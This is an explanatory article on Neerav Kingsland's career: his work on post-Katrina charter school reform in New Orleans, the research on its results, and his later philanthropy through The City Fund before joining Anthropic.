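# Neerav Kingsland: from New Orleans school reform to Anthropic

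## Who is Neerav Kingsland, and what did he do in New Orleans?

Neerav Kingsland is a business executive who spent the first part of his career in American school reform. From 2006 to 2014 he worked at New Schools for New Orleans (NSNO), a non-profit that launched charter schools and recruited educators after Hurricane Katrina, and he led it for the last two of those years. He then ran education giving for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation and for Reed Hastings of Netflix, and co-founded The City Fund, a national school-reform non-profit. He later joined the AI company Anthropic, where he is Chief Business Officer, according to MWC Barcelona's speaker page *Neerav Kingsland*.

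### The schools before and after the storm

A charter school is a publicly funded school run under contract by an independent organisation, usually a non-profit, whose board holds the contract for a set number of years. The school makes most of the decisions that a district office would otherwise make, including whom to hire and how to spend the budget. When the contract comes up for renewal, the public authority judges the school's performance, and a school that falls short may close, according to a page about one such school from NOLA Public Schools, the city's current district.

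New Orleans had five charter schools in the school year before Katrina. The elected Orleans Parish School Board (OPSB) ran the other 122 schools directly, and by most measures it ran them badly. *20 Years of Reinvention* (Langhorne and Canter, 2025) reports that nearly two in three students were in schools rated as failing, half never finished school, and under a fifth went on to college. *New Orleans-Style Education Reform* (Brinson, Boast and colleagues, 2012) adds that the district had gone through eight superintendents in eight years and was nearly bankrupt, and that FBI agents were investigating fraud from an office in the district's own building. Both accounts come from supporters of the reforms that followed. The first is by a pro-charter think tank. NSNO commissioned the second as a guide for other cities, and Kingsland was one of its four authors.

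In 2003, two years before Hurricane Katrina, Louisiana created the Recovery School District (RSD), a state agency that could take over schools that had missed minimum academic standards for four years in a row. By the summer of 2005, it had taken over a handful in New Orleans. Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, wrecking about 100 school buildings and scattering students and teachers across the country. That November, the legislature expanded the RSD's powers, and the agency took over 102 schools from the Orleans Parish School Board. The board converted most of its remaining schools into charters and directly ran only five.

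The OPSB also dismissed all of its teachers. Brinson and colleagues write that the board had no choice because it was short of cash and had no students. They acknowledge that the dismissals in effect disbanded the teachers' union, and that a lawsuit over the firings was still in court in January 2012. When schools reopened, they had to hire new staff, mostly without a union contract.

The RSD intended to hand as many of its schools as possible to charter operators, but it did not have enough operators it trusted. In the first round after the storm, the state board of education approved six of 44 applicants. Robelen (2007), in *La. Officials Selective in Granting 9 More Charters for New Orleans*, reported a similar outcome in February 2007, when 17 formal applications covering 28 schools yielded nine conditional approvals. Families were still returning, so the RSD had to run schools itself,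 34 of them by 2007–08. NSNO set out to address this shortage of people fit to hold a charter.

### Kingsland's route to NSNO

Kingsland grew up in small-town Indiana and moved to New Orleans at 18 to attend Tulane University, where he studied English and hoped to become a novelist. In 1999 he tutored at Woodson, a public school in the city. In a 2013 interview for Education Next's *By the Company It Keeps*, he recalled it as a dangerous school in a collapsing building with "no instruction going on". He was waiting tables in the French Quarter when he applied to Yale Law School, and he said he went because he needed a credential to open doors.

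At Yale he divided his time between education and human rights. He directed a student legal clinic on the adequacy of schooling and left for six months to work as a legal assistant at the war crimes tribunal in Sierra Leone. His team defended the high priest of a civil defence force that had fought Charles Taylor, the Liberian warlord and president. Three weeks in, all the other international lawyers on the team quit. Kingsland said he failed "time and time again" at the legal and political demands of the case and called the period the most humbling of his life. Back at Yale, he wrote a novel about the experience instead of the usual long legal article, and concluded from writing it that he did not want to be a writer.

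Katrina hit while he was still a student. He and two classmates formed the Hurricane Katrina Legal Clinic, and through his volunteering he met Sarah Usdin, who was setting up NSNO. He told Mead (2011), in *Neerav Kingsland, Chief Strategy Officer, New Schools New Orleans*, that he did "grunt legal work" to help establish the organisation. Usdin founded it in April 2006 and recruited him to the founding team. Accounts differ slightly on when he joined. Kingsland, who did complete his degree, has said that Usdin convinced him to "basically drop out of law school", but according to his biography in the NSNO guide, he joined after graduating.

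### What NSNO did

The state and the OPSB, not NSNO, had the power to grant and revoke charters. NSNO had donors' money and a staff that still numbered only about 15 by 2012. The Gates Foundation's *New Schools for New Orleans Inc* (2007) records an early commitment of $5,454,211 over four years for starting schools, expanding good ones and supporting "an orderly approach to school closure", so closure was part of the plan before the first NSNO school had opened.

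Most of the time and money went into starting schools, through a process known in the field as incubation. According to the guide by Brinson and colleagues, an incubator usually begins by recruiting and screening would-be founders. It pays each a salary for a year or more and trains them in management and finance while they write a plan for their school and visit successful ones. It then helps them assemble a board, apply for the charter, find a building and hire a leadership team before students arrive. The guide estimates the cost at $200,000 to $500,000 per school. Getting Smart's *Candler's new schools making a difference in NOLA* reports that founders at NSNO spent at least 13 months planning.

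Miller-McCoy Academy shows how this worked in practice. Its founders, Hardrick and Sanders, were principals of two struggling middle schools in Memphis and had no plans to leave. According to Education Week (2008), they came to New Orleans in May 2007 to help recruit principals, and over dinner NSNO's Matt Candler suggested that they start a charter school there. Two months later they had a detailed proposal and a name, which honours the mathematician Kelly Miller and the inventor Elijah McCoy. NSNO agreed to back it, the charter won approval that December, and NSNO's first group of incubated schools opened in 2008. NSNO had chosen the two founders before they had a plan, an approach Kingsland later defended. He thought charter investors focused too much on business models and too little on picking the right person.

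New schools needed teachers, and NSNO paid for much of the recruiting. NSNO and the New Teacher Project, a national training organisation, backed TeachNOLA, which trained people from other professions to teach. Education Week (2007) reported that TeachNOLA helped place 100 teachers in the city's schools in 2007. Brinson and colleagues estimate that by 2011, 30 per cent of the city's teachers had come through either the New Teacher Project or Teach For America, which places recent graduates in poor schools.

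The new schools varied widely in how much they hired from the dismissed workforce. Sophie B. Wright, a charter school under a veteran district principal, hired mainly teachers who had worked for the OPSB. The head of Akili Academy, which opened in 2008, wanted a mixed staff but hired mostly first-year Teach For America recruits from outside the city. He said that teachers from the old system lost interest within a minute of hearing that the contracted day ran from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m.

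NSNO's third line of work was advising government. Kingsland told Mead that it acted "more like a think tank" for the RSD and the state, helping them decide how to monitor charter schools, which to expand and which to close. The thinking behind this work became the policy he named relinquishment, in which educators run schools, families choose among them and government regulates performance and equity. Some of that regulation came late, and the RSD was still building a common enrolment system in 2012. The city had gone years without one, which confused parents and led to allegations that certain charter schools were handling admissions improperly.

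NSNO had unusual influence over public schools for a private body. Brinson and colleagues write that it and other non-profits had "assumed many government-related functions", including policy development. In an interview published as *Straight Up Conversation* (Hess, 2012), the education scholar Rick Hess asked Kingsland whom NSNO answered to. Kingsland said that it was morally accountable to the city's students and, in practice, to its funders; he did not mention voters. Hess also raised the charge that outsiders had imposed a racist and exploitative reform. Kingsland rejected it, but granted that parents whom the old system had failed had every reason to be suspicious. The guide he co-wrote goes further, conceding that poor outreach had helped to leave the early reforms without grassroots backing, "to the city's detriment".

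### The federal grant

In 2010 NSNO won a grant from Investing in Innovation, or i3, a federal competition within the economic stimulus programme. About 1,700 organisations applied and 49 won. Published figures for NSNO's award range from $28 million to nearly $34 million because some include the private match that winners had to raise, worth 20 per cent of the grant. ProPublica's *Grant* (2012), an entry in a database of stimulus spending, lists the federal award at $28,016,682, dated 1 October 2010. The match brought the total to $33.6 million. Kingsland's figure of $33 million, in the interview with Mead, includes the match.

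NSNO and the RSD would use the money to turn the lowest-performing 5 per cent of the city's schools over to charter operators each year, replacing the bottom quarter after five years. According to *Innovation Grants Prove Influential Stimulus Tool* (Brownstein, 2011), the plan also aimed to bring charter enrolment close to 90 per cent of students and to try the same method in Memphis and Nashville.

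Work began with nine schools that the state still rated "academically unacceptable". Education Week (2011) reported that by April 2011 NSNO had picked three operators, two established and one new, to take over three of the nine that autumn. The new operator was most likely Crescent City Schools, a network incubated by NSNO that opened its first school, Harriet Tubman, in 2011. ProPublica lists $760,000 in federal money for the network. Under the terms in the RSD and NSNO's *Organizing and Mobilizing Public School Parents RFP*, private donors supplied a sixth of every award for taking over a failing school, so the full award would have been about $912,000.

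Other shares of the grant were $1.38 million for the operator of Sci Academy, a high school that NSNO was helping to expand; $1 million for each of three charter operators in Tennessee; and $2.6 million for Stanford University. In mid-2012, about $12 million was listed under NSNO's own name, and the grant had more than three years left to run. Stanford's CREDO, a research centre that studies charter schools, later evaluated the project. Patrick Dobard, who led the RSD from 2012, said the project reached 13 schools in New Orleans and eight in Tennessee.

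### Chief executive, closures and departure

Kingsland said in *Straight-Up Conversation* (Hess, 2014) that he started at NSNO with legal work, moved to staffing and then to launching charter schools, and then ran the organisation day to day for about a year and a half as chief strategy officer. He became chief executive in spring 2012, when Usdin stepped back. The federal grants had by then raised NSNO's annual budget from $4–5 million to $10–12 million, and that year it began to co-manage a further $25 million from the Arnold Foundation, which later employed him. He estimated that as chief executive he spent about 40 per cent of his time on citywide strategy, another 40 per cent on managing the organisation, and 20 per cent on its programmes, which his colleagues knew better than he did.

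He gave NSNO a single target of 50,000 "high-quality seats", meaning a place in a good school for every student it expected the city to have. In 2012, he thought that perhaps only a quarter of the city's schools were truly high-performing. Two years later, NSNO put the share of students in high-quality schools at a third, according to Education Next's *Next for Neerav, NSNO, and NOLA*.

NSNO's incubation programme produced the RSD's best charter high school and elementary school, but also the RSD's lowest-performing charter school. Brinson and colleagues attribute the mixed results to inexperienced founders, whose success was hard to predict. From 2010, NSNO put most of its school money into operators with a track record. Kingsland admitted to Hess in 2012 that some schools had won approval that "probably shouldn't have", and that tighter standards would have kept children out of them.

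Between 2008 and early 2014, the city opened 49 charter schools, while 40 schools closed or passed to a charter operator. The authorities shut 12 charter schools for poor performance. When asked in 2014 about his biggest misstep, Kingsland named bad investments in charter schools that later failed. He said this had been the hardest part of the job, and that nothing was harder on children and families than a school closing. A system that relies on replacing its weakest schools will keep closing some, however well it picks founders, but he never suggested giving up the practice.

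In the spring of 2014, when 91 per cent of the city's public school students attended charter schools, NSNO announced that Kingsland would leave that summer. His colleagues Maggie Runyan-Shefa and Michael Stone succeeded him as joint chief executives, and he began working independently, advising other cities that wanted to follow New Orleans's example.

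## What did he mean by "relinquishment", and does the evidence support it?

In 2013, Kingsland listed the three principles of relinquishment for Education Next: educator-run schools, family choice and government regulation. He argued for the idea in guest posts on Rick Hess's blog in January 2012 and November 2013.

### The argument

In *An Open Letter to Urban Superintendents in the United States of America* (2012), Kingsland divided superintendents into two types. "Reformers" try to make the government-run system work better, while "Relinquishers" move power out of it, to parents and educators. He thought both meant well but that only Relinquishers had a sound strategy. He told superintendents to stop expecting their own views on curriculum, teacher evaluation or technology to bring dramatic gains, and instead to expand good charter schools until they made up the whole district, which he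 expected to take five to fifteen years. Later that week, in the post *Why Charter Districts Can Work* (2012), he predicted that such districts would execute better, attract more talent and innovate more.

Many districts already used a milder approach, the portfolio model, in which a district oversees a changing mix of independently run schools, expanding some and closing others, but may still run many schools itself. In *Part II* (2013) of his second series, Kingsland put about 35 of the country's 100 largest districts in this group. He knew of only one sitting superintendent, Patrick Dobard of the RSD, who was committed to an all-charter district.

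Like relinquishment, vouchers rely on choice, letting families spend public money at private schools. As the economists Harris and Larsen explain in *Taken by Storm* (2018), the difference is that a public agency decides who may run a charter school, regulates it, and can close it under a performance contract.

Kingsland did not expect other cities to follow quickly. He told Hess in April 2014 that relinquishment was a "30 to 40-year project". Politics was the main obstacle, and he admitted that its supporters had not yet made their case to the general public. He was also not sure that the charter sector could have delivered the New Orleans reforms if 20 cities had asked for them the next day.

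### How it works in New Orleans

Charter operators in New Orleans can pay and dismiss staff largely as they see fit because Louisiana's teacher tenure rules do not apply to them. Kingsland described this as handing power back to educators, but the power went mostly to school leaders. *The New Orleans Post-Katrina School Reforms* (Harris and Carroll, 2025) cites a 2014 survey of 323 teachers who had worked in the city before Katrina and returned afterwards. More of them reported losing autonomy than gaining it.

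Choice replaced a system in which a child's address largely determined the school. At first each school took its own applications, as colleges do. Schools with too many applicants were supposed to hold a lottery, but nobody enforced this. A common application called the OneApp followed, on which families rank the schools they want. A computer then assigns places in rounds. Each child applies to a first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its number of places. The rest apply to their next choice, where they may displace children with provisional places. Places become final when every child either has one or has run out of listed schools. Families gain nothing by hiding their true preferences, but the system is complex enough that some misunderstand and distrust it, according to Education Next's *New Orleans Reforms Boost Student Performance* (2015).

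As regulator, the state graded schools from A to F, mostly on test scores and, for high schools, graduation rates. The RSD regularly closed or reassigned schools with an F when their contracts came up for renewal. Harris and Larsen count more than 40 schools that the RSD opened after Katrina and later replaced, in a city with about 80 schools at any one time. Kingsland's principle covers equity as well as results. He told Hess that an operator not "serving every kid" should lose the privilege of running a school.

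### Charter schools against district schools

When he left NSNO, Kingsland said that New Orleans had gone from the second-lowest district in Louisiana to about the 47th percentile in the state. The city did rank 67th of 68 districts in 2004–05. The 47th percentile is plausible if he meant the position of the average student, who was at about the 30th percentile before the storm and would have reached about the 46th by 2014, given the rise in scores that Harris and Larsen record. That rise does not by itself show that the reforms caused it, and two groups of researchers have tried to determine whether they did.

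Kingsland himself pointed to the work of CREDO, the Stanford research centre. CREDO's *Charter School Performance in Louisiana* (2013) compared each charter student with a "virtual twin", built from up to seven students in the traditional public schools that the charter school's students had come from. These students matched the charter student on previous test score, grade, sex, race, poverty, English proficiency and special education. CREDO averaged their scores a year later and compared the result with the charter student's progress.

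Between 2007 and 2011, students in New Orleans charter schools gained the equivalent of four extra months of learning a year in reading and five in maths. Of the 52 charter schools that CREDO could assess individually, 26 did significantly better than their local alternatives in reading and 32 in maths. Three did worse in reading and two in maths. Nationally, only 25 per cent of charter schools did better in reading and 29 per cent in maths.

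These are good results for the charter schools, but they test relinquishment only indirectly, because it is a claim about whole systems. Nearly 80 per cent of the city's students already attended charter schools, so the comparison depended on a shrinking set of district-run schools and on schools elsewhere that had taken in evacuees. Matching also cannot capture everything that leads a family to choose a charter school. CREDO's figures for poor students are also hard to reconcile, because they show no significant benefit for students in poverty as a whole but a large one for Black students in poverty, who made up nearly all of that group.

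CREDO also had ties to NSNO. NSNO commissioned an earlier CREDO assessment of the city's charter schools, according to New Orleans Magazine's *Charter schools making the grade*, and Stanford later received a share of NSNO's federal grant. CREDO states that it reached its 2013 findings independently.

### New Orleans against other districts

The Education Research Alliance for New Orleans, a centre at Tulane University, asked whether the reforms had improved the city's public schools as a whole, which is closer to Kingsland's question. Its founder, Douglas Harris, gave the first answer in 2015 in Education Next's *Good News for New Orleans*. He and his colleagues estimated the effect by taking the change in New Orleans's scores between 2005 and 2012 and subtracting the change in similar Louisiana districts that Katrina or Hurricane Rita had also hit. This removes the effect of whatever the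 two groups shared, such as new state tests and some of the disruption from the storms. The method works only if scores in both groups would have moved in parallel without the reforms, as they had before Katrina.

The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an effect of 0.4 to about the 65th. The higher figure came from comparing different children in the same grades before and after the storm. The lower one came from tracking children who had left and come back, but the researchers could follow them only until 2009, when the new system was still taking shape, and the results for them were often not statistically significant. Harris nevertheless knew of no other district that had improved so much in so short a time. Kingsland's biography on Ed Post cites the same range and describes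 the school system as still "far from excellent".

Later work extended the data to 2014 and added graduation and college outcomes. The table compares the policy brief *What Effect Did the New Orleans School Reforms Have on Student Achievement* (Harris and Larsen, 2018) with the 2021 revision of *Taken by Storm*.

| Outcome | Estimated effect, 2018 brief | Estimated effect, 2021 revision |
|---|---|---|
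| Test scores | 11–16 percentile points | 0.40–0.47 standard deviations (roughly 16–18 percentile points) |
| High school graduation | 3–9 percentage points | 9–13 percentage points |
| College entry | 8–15 percentage points | 7–11 percentage points |
| College graduation | 3–5 percentage points | 2–3 percentage points |

The college figures matter more than their size suggests. A school threatened with closure has reason to teach to the test or record dropouts as transfers, but it does not collect the data on who goes to college. Only about 10 per cent of the city's students had been finishing college within the period studied, so a rise of even two or three percentage points is substantial.

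The Arnold Foundation, which later employed Kingsland, helped fund this research. Harris and Larsen say that the money covered only travel and support staff, and that no funder had a right to review the work.

### Other explanations for the gains

Scores might have risen after Katrina simply because the schools had fewer poor children, since the worst-flooded neighbourhoods were also the poorest and their residents were the least likely to return. Harris and his colleagues tested this with census data and the earlier scores of returning students. They concluded that population change could explain at most 0.02 to 0.06 standard deviations, about a tenth of the larger estimate. Harris and Larsen later found that 80 per cent of the students in grades 2 to 8 in 2007 had attended the city's public schools before the storm. When they restricted the analysis to such students, the results hardly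 changed. Trauma and disruption probably lowered scores in the early years, which would make the reforms look less effective than they were.

Extra money is harder to rule out as an explanation. By 2014 the city's schools were spending $1,358 (13 per cent) more per student than the comparison group, partly thanks to philanthropy. Harris and Carroll think the extra money helped, but doubt it would have achieved much under the old district, which was poor at turning money into better schooling. New Orleans got the money and the reforms together, so nobody can say how it would have fared with only one. Despite the increase, spending on instruction fell by 10 per cent relative to other districts, while administrative spending rose by 66 per cent, because schools hired more managers and paid them more.

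### Which principle did the work?

Harris and Carroll attribute essentially all of the improvement, especially in the first decade, to closures and takeovers that replaced the operators of weak schools with better ones. Children in elementary and middle schools that closed did at least as well afterwards as similar children elsewhere. High school students had less time to recover, and a closure could disrupt their progress toward graduation. Harris and Carroll also stress that regulators considered students' progress as well as their final scores, which tend to count against schools with disadvantaged intakes.

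This supports Kingsland's third principle, regulation, much more directly than his second, choice. In 2015 Harris could not say whether competition for students had contributed. The state's voucher programme offers a further hint, because it gave families choice without the same pressure on weak schools to close. After three years, the students who used it had lower maths and English scores than they would otherwise have had. Researchers still dispute why, but part of the reason may be that private schools' teaching did not match the state tests.

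In *Part III* (2013), Kingsland conceded that the New Orleans evidence was "of questionable external validity", meaning that the results might not hold in other places. Harris and Carroll agree. New Orleans started near the bottom, had extra money, and attracted young teachers who wanted to help rebuild it, a combination few other cities could count on.

### Low scores and a plateau

Critics also objected that results remained poor despite the gains. Kingsland agreed, telling Hess that the city's students were "not college and career ready on the whole", but he thought it a mistake to dismiss the growth or assume it would stop. He had been bolder in the open letter, predicting that New Orleans would probably overtake the Louisiana average within five years, though he acknowledged that this was a low bar because the state ranked 49th in the country. By 2020 the average student in the city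 had risen from the 22nd percentile nationally to the 37th, according to Tulane School of Liberal Arts Magazine's *The New Orleans Issue* (2020).

The prediction did not come true. Most outcomes peaked around 2015 and then levelled off near the state average. Langhorne, a supporter of the reforms, blames the harder tests that Louisiana began to introduce in 2014. She cites CREDO's *City Study 2019* (2019), which measured students' yearly progress up to 2017, as evidence that the schools were still improving. Harder tests are probably only part of the explanation. Harris and Larsen saw the gains flatten in 2013, before the change, in a comparison of New Orleans with districts that took the same tests. The city has kept most of its gains. Its scores fell further than the state's during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it has since made up the loss on most measures.

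New Schools for New Orleans (2025) uses longer comparisons, reporting that the graduation rate rose from 54 per cent for the class of 2004 to 79 per cent for the class of 2023, and that the share of failing schools fell from 61 per cent to zero. The graduation figures are informative because the state's rate rose much less, from 69 to 83 per cent. The figures on failing schools are weaker evidence because Louisiana changed its definition of failure between the two measurements.

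Kristen Buras, a researcher who has written a book about the city's Black teachers, distrusts the numbers altogether. According to NEPC's *New Report Questions the Claimed Success of New Orleans' Charter School Reform* (2025), she argues that the state's standards have shifted over 20 years and that allegations of grade-fixing and weak state monitoring make the charter schools' data unreliable. Shifting standards would weaken simple before-and-after comparisons, but they matter much less for the Alliance's main estimates, which compare New Orleans with districts under the same state rules. Grade-fixing could distort high school graduation rates but could not easily produce the rise in college graduation.

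### Access and discipline

Buras's other evidence is testimony from students, parents and teachers, who described a punitive culture that put discipline ahead of children's well-being. The Alliance's own surveys are broadly consistent with this. In 2018–19, half of the city's students said their teachers cared about them, compared with 63 per cent in similar schools nationally. Black students rated their schools' climate lower than white students did. No such surveys exist from before Katrina, so these results cannot show whether the reforms made school climate worse.

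The evidence on expulsions is clearer. The expulsion rate rose by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points in the early years, an increase of at least 140 per cent. Some principals also admitted to cherry-picking students, for example by holding invitation-only events or steering away children they considered a poor fit. A school whose survival depends on its test scores has an obvious motive to do this. The city responded with systems that took some control over admissions and expulsions away from schools, and expulsions fell back to near their earlier level. Kingsland told Hess that other cities should have such systems in place from the start.

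Choice has lengthened the average journey to school by at least two miles and nearly doubled transport costs. A quarter of bus journeys take 50 minutes or more. Since 2019 most elementary schools have given priority to applicants who live within half a mile. This spares some children a long journey, but it favours white and better-off families, who are more likely to live near the schools in highest demand. Kingsland already thought in 2013 that a relinquished system should "probably" allow some form of neighbourhood school.

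### Elected control and the return to the school board

The state took over the schools with little public input. Kingsland admitted in *Part III* that elites drove the campaign for school choice at least as much as the families it was meant to help, and that Black Americans were divided over it. He asked himself what kind of body should govern a relinquished system and answered, "I don't know". Defenders of the takeover can point to surveys in which most parents and voters said the reforms had improved the schools, but approving of the reforms afterward is not the same as consenting to them, and test scores can't settle who should have made the decision.

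In May 2016 the legislature ordered the RSD to return its New Orleans schools to the Orleans Parish School Board within two years. The transfer was complete by July 2018. The elected board regained oversight, but charter operators kept control of staffing, curriculum and teaching. That December the board voted to hand McDonogh 35, the last school it ran directly, to a charter operator. In 2022 state legislators rejected a bill that would have let the board decide how much autonomy operators should have.

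None of this contradicted relinquishment, since Kingsland's principles require government to regulate schools but do not specify which government. But it left people unsure who was responsible for what. Parents take complaints to a district that has little power to act on them. Many schools want more help than the district can give. The district also miscalculated school funding, which cost schools nearly $600 per student.

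The board has since moved partly away from the model. In February 2024 it voted to open and directly run the Leah Chase School, which opened for the 2024–25 year. The school was still the city's only non-charter public school in August 2025, according to Carroll and Harris's *Creating and sustaining a new kind of education system after Hurricane Katrina* (2025), but the board had already told its superintendent to draw up a plan for running more.

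## How did he take the New Orleans approach to other cities?

Kingsland told Hess that he was leaving NSNO in 2014 partly because eight years was a long time to spend at one organisation. He had also often wondered what he added that his senior colleagues could not, and thought he would be more useful in cities that had not yet been through such reforms. He planned to work alone for about six months, learn what cities and states needed, and then decide whether to start a new organisation.

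He hoped to advise non-profits modelled on NSNO, such as New Schools for Baton Rouge, and any governor, mayor or superintendent who wanted to copy New Orleans. The six months became about a year. The Org, an online staff directory, lists his firm as Kingsland Consulting, and a conference biography from June 2015 still describes him as a consultant to cities. It is unclear which cities hired him and what he did for them.

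### Working for two donors

On 15 July 2015 the Arnold Foundation announced that Kingsland had joined as senior education fellow, in charge of its work on schools. In the announcement, Arnold Ventures' *Neerav Kingsland Joins Laura and John Arnold Foundation as Senior Education Fellow* (2015), he called helping other cities create high-performing schools his "personal mission". John Arnold, a former hedge-fund manager, and his wife Laura had by then committed about $50 million to improving schools in New Orleans. Brown (2016), in *Netflix chief to launch $100M education fund*, put the foundation's education giving at nearly $150 million over four years.

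In January 2016, while keeping his existing post, he also became chief executive of a new $100 million education fund set up by Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Hastings kept formal control as the fund's only trustee, according to Huddleston (2016), in *The CEO of Netflix Is Making a Huge Donation to Education*. The first grants, worth $1.5 million, helped minority students get to college. Later grants are harder to trace because Hastings gave through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that manages money for many donors. Ultican (2018), in *Destroy Public Education, Version 2.0*, called these grants "dark money".

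Kingsland soon largely combined the two jobs. In April 2016 he wrote on his blog that Chris Barbic and Ken Bubp were joining the "combined efforts" of both funders. Barbic had led Tennessee's Achievement School District, a state agency that took over failing schools and handed many of them to charter operators, much as the RSD had done.

The Arnold post appears to have ended in summer 2018, when the foundation moved its education staff and giving into The City Fund. It is harder to tell when the Hastings post ended, though Hastings became one of the new organisation's two main donors.

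### The City Fund's plan

Kingsland announced The City Fund on his blog on 31 July 2018, with himself as managing partner and 13 other founding members. Barbic and Bubp came with him from the Arnold Foundation. Others included Kevin Huffman, who had helped create the Achievement School District as Tennessee's education commissioner; David Harris, founder of The Mind Trust, an Indianapolis non-profit similar to NSNO; and Ethan Gray, whose organisation Education Cities had linked such non-profits across two dozen cities. Education Cities had a budget of around $3 million in 2016. The City Fund claimed to have raised $200 million, according to Chalkbeat's *With big names and $200 million, a new group is forming* (2018). Chalkbeat, an education news site, takes money from several of The City Fund's donors.

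The City Fund promoted the portfolio model, a name that Paul Hill of the University of Washington coined by analogy with investing. Chalkbeat's *What is the ‘portfolio model’ of running schools?* (2019) notes that many supporters have since come to dislike its financial overtones.

This aim was more modest than the all-charter districts of relinquishment. In 2018 The City Fund told donors that charter schools would often serve 30 to 50 per cent of a city's students, and that competition would help the other schools improve. A common rating system would identify the best schools to expand and the worst to replace, whoever ran them, and families would apply to all schools through one enrolment system. District schools could remain, preferably with freedoms like a charter school's.

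In a presentation to donors that Chalkbeat obtained (*40 cities in 10 years*, 2018), the group set a target of ten cities fully using the model by 2021 and ten more making progress, with about a million students affected. It hoped to reach 30 to 40 cities within a decade. It would invest $15–25 million in each city over the first three years, take seats on the boards of local non-profits, and leave after seven to ten years. The group also wrote of influencing "every major city in America". Kingsland told Chalkbeat that he would now add "if evidence and demand follows".

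The presentation also assumed that cities could make these changes without more public money, with donors covering the transition. But New Orleans had received extra money along with its reforms, and Douglas Harris, the Tulane economist whose results The City Fund cited, doubted that other cities could match its gains "on the cheap". Kingsland replied that the effects of higher school spending were small.

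### How much money was there, and whose was it?

Published accounts disagree on the starting sum. Chalkbeat's launch story first attributed more than $200 million to Arnold and Hastings together, according to a passage quoted in education historian Diane Ravitch's blog post *new group created by rightwing foundations to promote more charters in cities* (2018). Chalkbeat then clarified that some of the money might have come from others. Inside Philanthropy's *Behind a Big Bet by Top K-12 Philanthropists* gives $75 million over three years from Arnold and, citing Chalkbeat, $125 million from Hastings. Ultican says each gave $100 million.

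If Kingsland's own figure is correct, both splits are wrong. In December 2018 he told Chalkbeat that the correct total was $189 million, and that this included money from other donors. The other donors were the Gates, Dell and Walton foundations and the Ballmer Group. The $125 million looks like the inflated total of $200 million minus Arnold's $75 million. The Arnold figure is more credible, since Inside Philanthropy had spoken to the foundation. If Arnold did give $75 million, and the $189 million includes a $10 million grant from Gates, Hastings gave at most $104 million.

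By 2020 The City Fund had raised $225 million and awarded more than $110 million in grants, many of them multi-year, according to Chalkbeat's *A major new player in education giving, The City Fund*. About $83 million of the grant money went to nine local non-profits.

| City | Local non-profit | Grants listed by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | RootED | $21 million |
| Indianapolis | The Mind Trust | $18 million |
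| Baton Rouge | New Schools for Baton Rouge | $13.49 million |
| New Orleans | NSNO | $7 million |
| St. Louis | The Opportunity Trust | $5.5 million |
| Newark | New Jersey Children's Foundation | $5.33 million |
| Memphis | Memphis Education Fund | $5 million |
| San Antonio | City Education Partners | $4.98 million |
| Atlanta | redefinED Atlanta | $2.75 million |

Two of the four largest grants went to organisations that City Fund partners had once led, The Mind Trust and NSNO.

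### From donor to school in Denver

The City Fund had a practical reason to work through local groups. Gray's 2013 plan to bring the portfolio model to Kansas City had collapsed in a public outcry, partly because it came from a national organisation with few ties to the city. The local groups, known in the field as "quarterbacks", pass on donors' money to schools, parent groups and teacher-training organisations, and press for policies such as common enrolment.

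In Denver the quarterback was RootED, a local non-profit that opened in about 2017. Chalkbeat's *The City Fund's next steps* (2018) reported that it had made roughly $3 million in grants by December 2018, partly with City Fund money. Some grants went directly to charter schools, and others went to district schools in "innovation zones", where a non-profit oversees the schools and teachers can vote to waive parts of their labour contract. RootED also paid community groups that organised parents to speak out about the search for a new superintendent.

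Spending in Denver grew quickly. In July 2019 a City Fund consultant told the superintendent, Susana Cordova, that the organisation had invested more than $21 million in improving the city's schools. But candidates backed by the teachers' union then won control of the school board. The new board in effect stopped closing low-performing schools, the part of the approach that had probably done most to raise results in New Orleans. A working group also recommended scrapping the district's school ratings. Kingsland said that if such scepticism proved widespread, it would be an important sign of which policies could last.

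### Public School Allies

The City Fund's staff had prepared for political fights by founding Public School Allies in 2018. American law allows this type of non-profit to do much more lobbying and election work than an ordinary charity. Gary Borden, one of The City Fund's 14 founding members, ran it. Hastings and Arnold gave it $15 million to spend over three years, according to Chalkbeat's *Political arm of charter-friendly group The City Fund has $15 million* (2019).

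School board elections are cheap, so Public School Allies could become a major backer with small sums. In St. Louis, it put $20,000 behind Adam Layne, about two-thirds of all the money spent in the race, and he won a seat. In Newark, it gave $60,000 to support three candidates, all of whom won against opponents who spent less than $10,000. In Atlanta, it gave $1,500 to Aretta Baldon, who won with just over 500 votes. These wins do not show that the money decided the races. Patti Radle, the school board president in San Antonio, turned down the group's support because she did not want her opponents to link her to outside groups, and she still won.

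By far the largest early donation, $1 million, went to the Louisiana affiliate of a national group that mainly promotes private-school vouchers. Borden said the money was for the affiliate's work on charter schools. The affiliate supported five candidates for the state board of education. Four won outright and one reached a runoff.

The spending continued after Kingsland's time. City Desk's *APS PAC money* reported that the political arm, by then also known as City Fund Action, gave $300,000 in August 2025 to a New Mexico group backing four candidates for the Albuquerque school board. The group became the largest contributor to each candidate's campaign.

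### Donors, unions and elected boards

Ravitch describes The City Fund as a channel for billionaires with no ties to the cities whose schools they want to change. It has staff but no members, and local groups that disagree with it have far smaller budgets. Ultican adds that when a district gives a school to a private board, residents can no longer vote out the people who run it. Critics could point to a December speech in which Hastings, then on The City Fund's board, called for non-profits to expand "year by year" and take over low-performing district schools. He added that high-performing district schools should stay as they were.

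Unions have a further reason to object, because few charter schools have unionised staff. Some supporters of the portfolio model told Chalkbeat that weakening teachers' unions was a key goal. Another objection is that districts lose money when students leave for new schools and may have to close old schools, as Oakland and St. Louis were preparing to do in 2020.

Some of the criticism goes too far. Ultican argues that The City Fund and similar groups break tax law by trying to influence legislation, but American charities may lobby within limits, and Public School Allies exists because those limits are tight. The donors also sometimes faced well-funded opponents. New Jersey's main teachers' union put $6.7 million into state legislative races in 2017.

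Kingsland answered that The City Fund helped local leaders and wanted only policies that they supported. He acknowledged the financial pressure on districts and said the group would help with planning and push for more school funding overall. His appeal to local leaders is not fully convincing, because The City Fund paid many of those leaders' organisations, planned to sit on their boards, and had a sister group that helped elect candidates. The best evidence for his position is Denver, where voters rejected parts of the programme and the school board acted on that.

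Free-market supporters of school choice complained instead that the model gives officials too much power to close schools that parents like. Jay Greene of the University of Arkansas wrote to John Arnold that Arnold's foundation demanded rigorous evidence in medicine and other policy areas but not for its own education strategy.

### Results outside New Orleans

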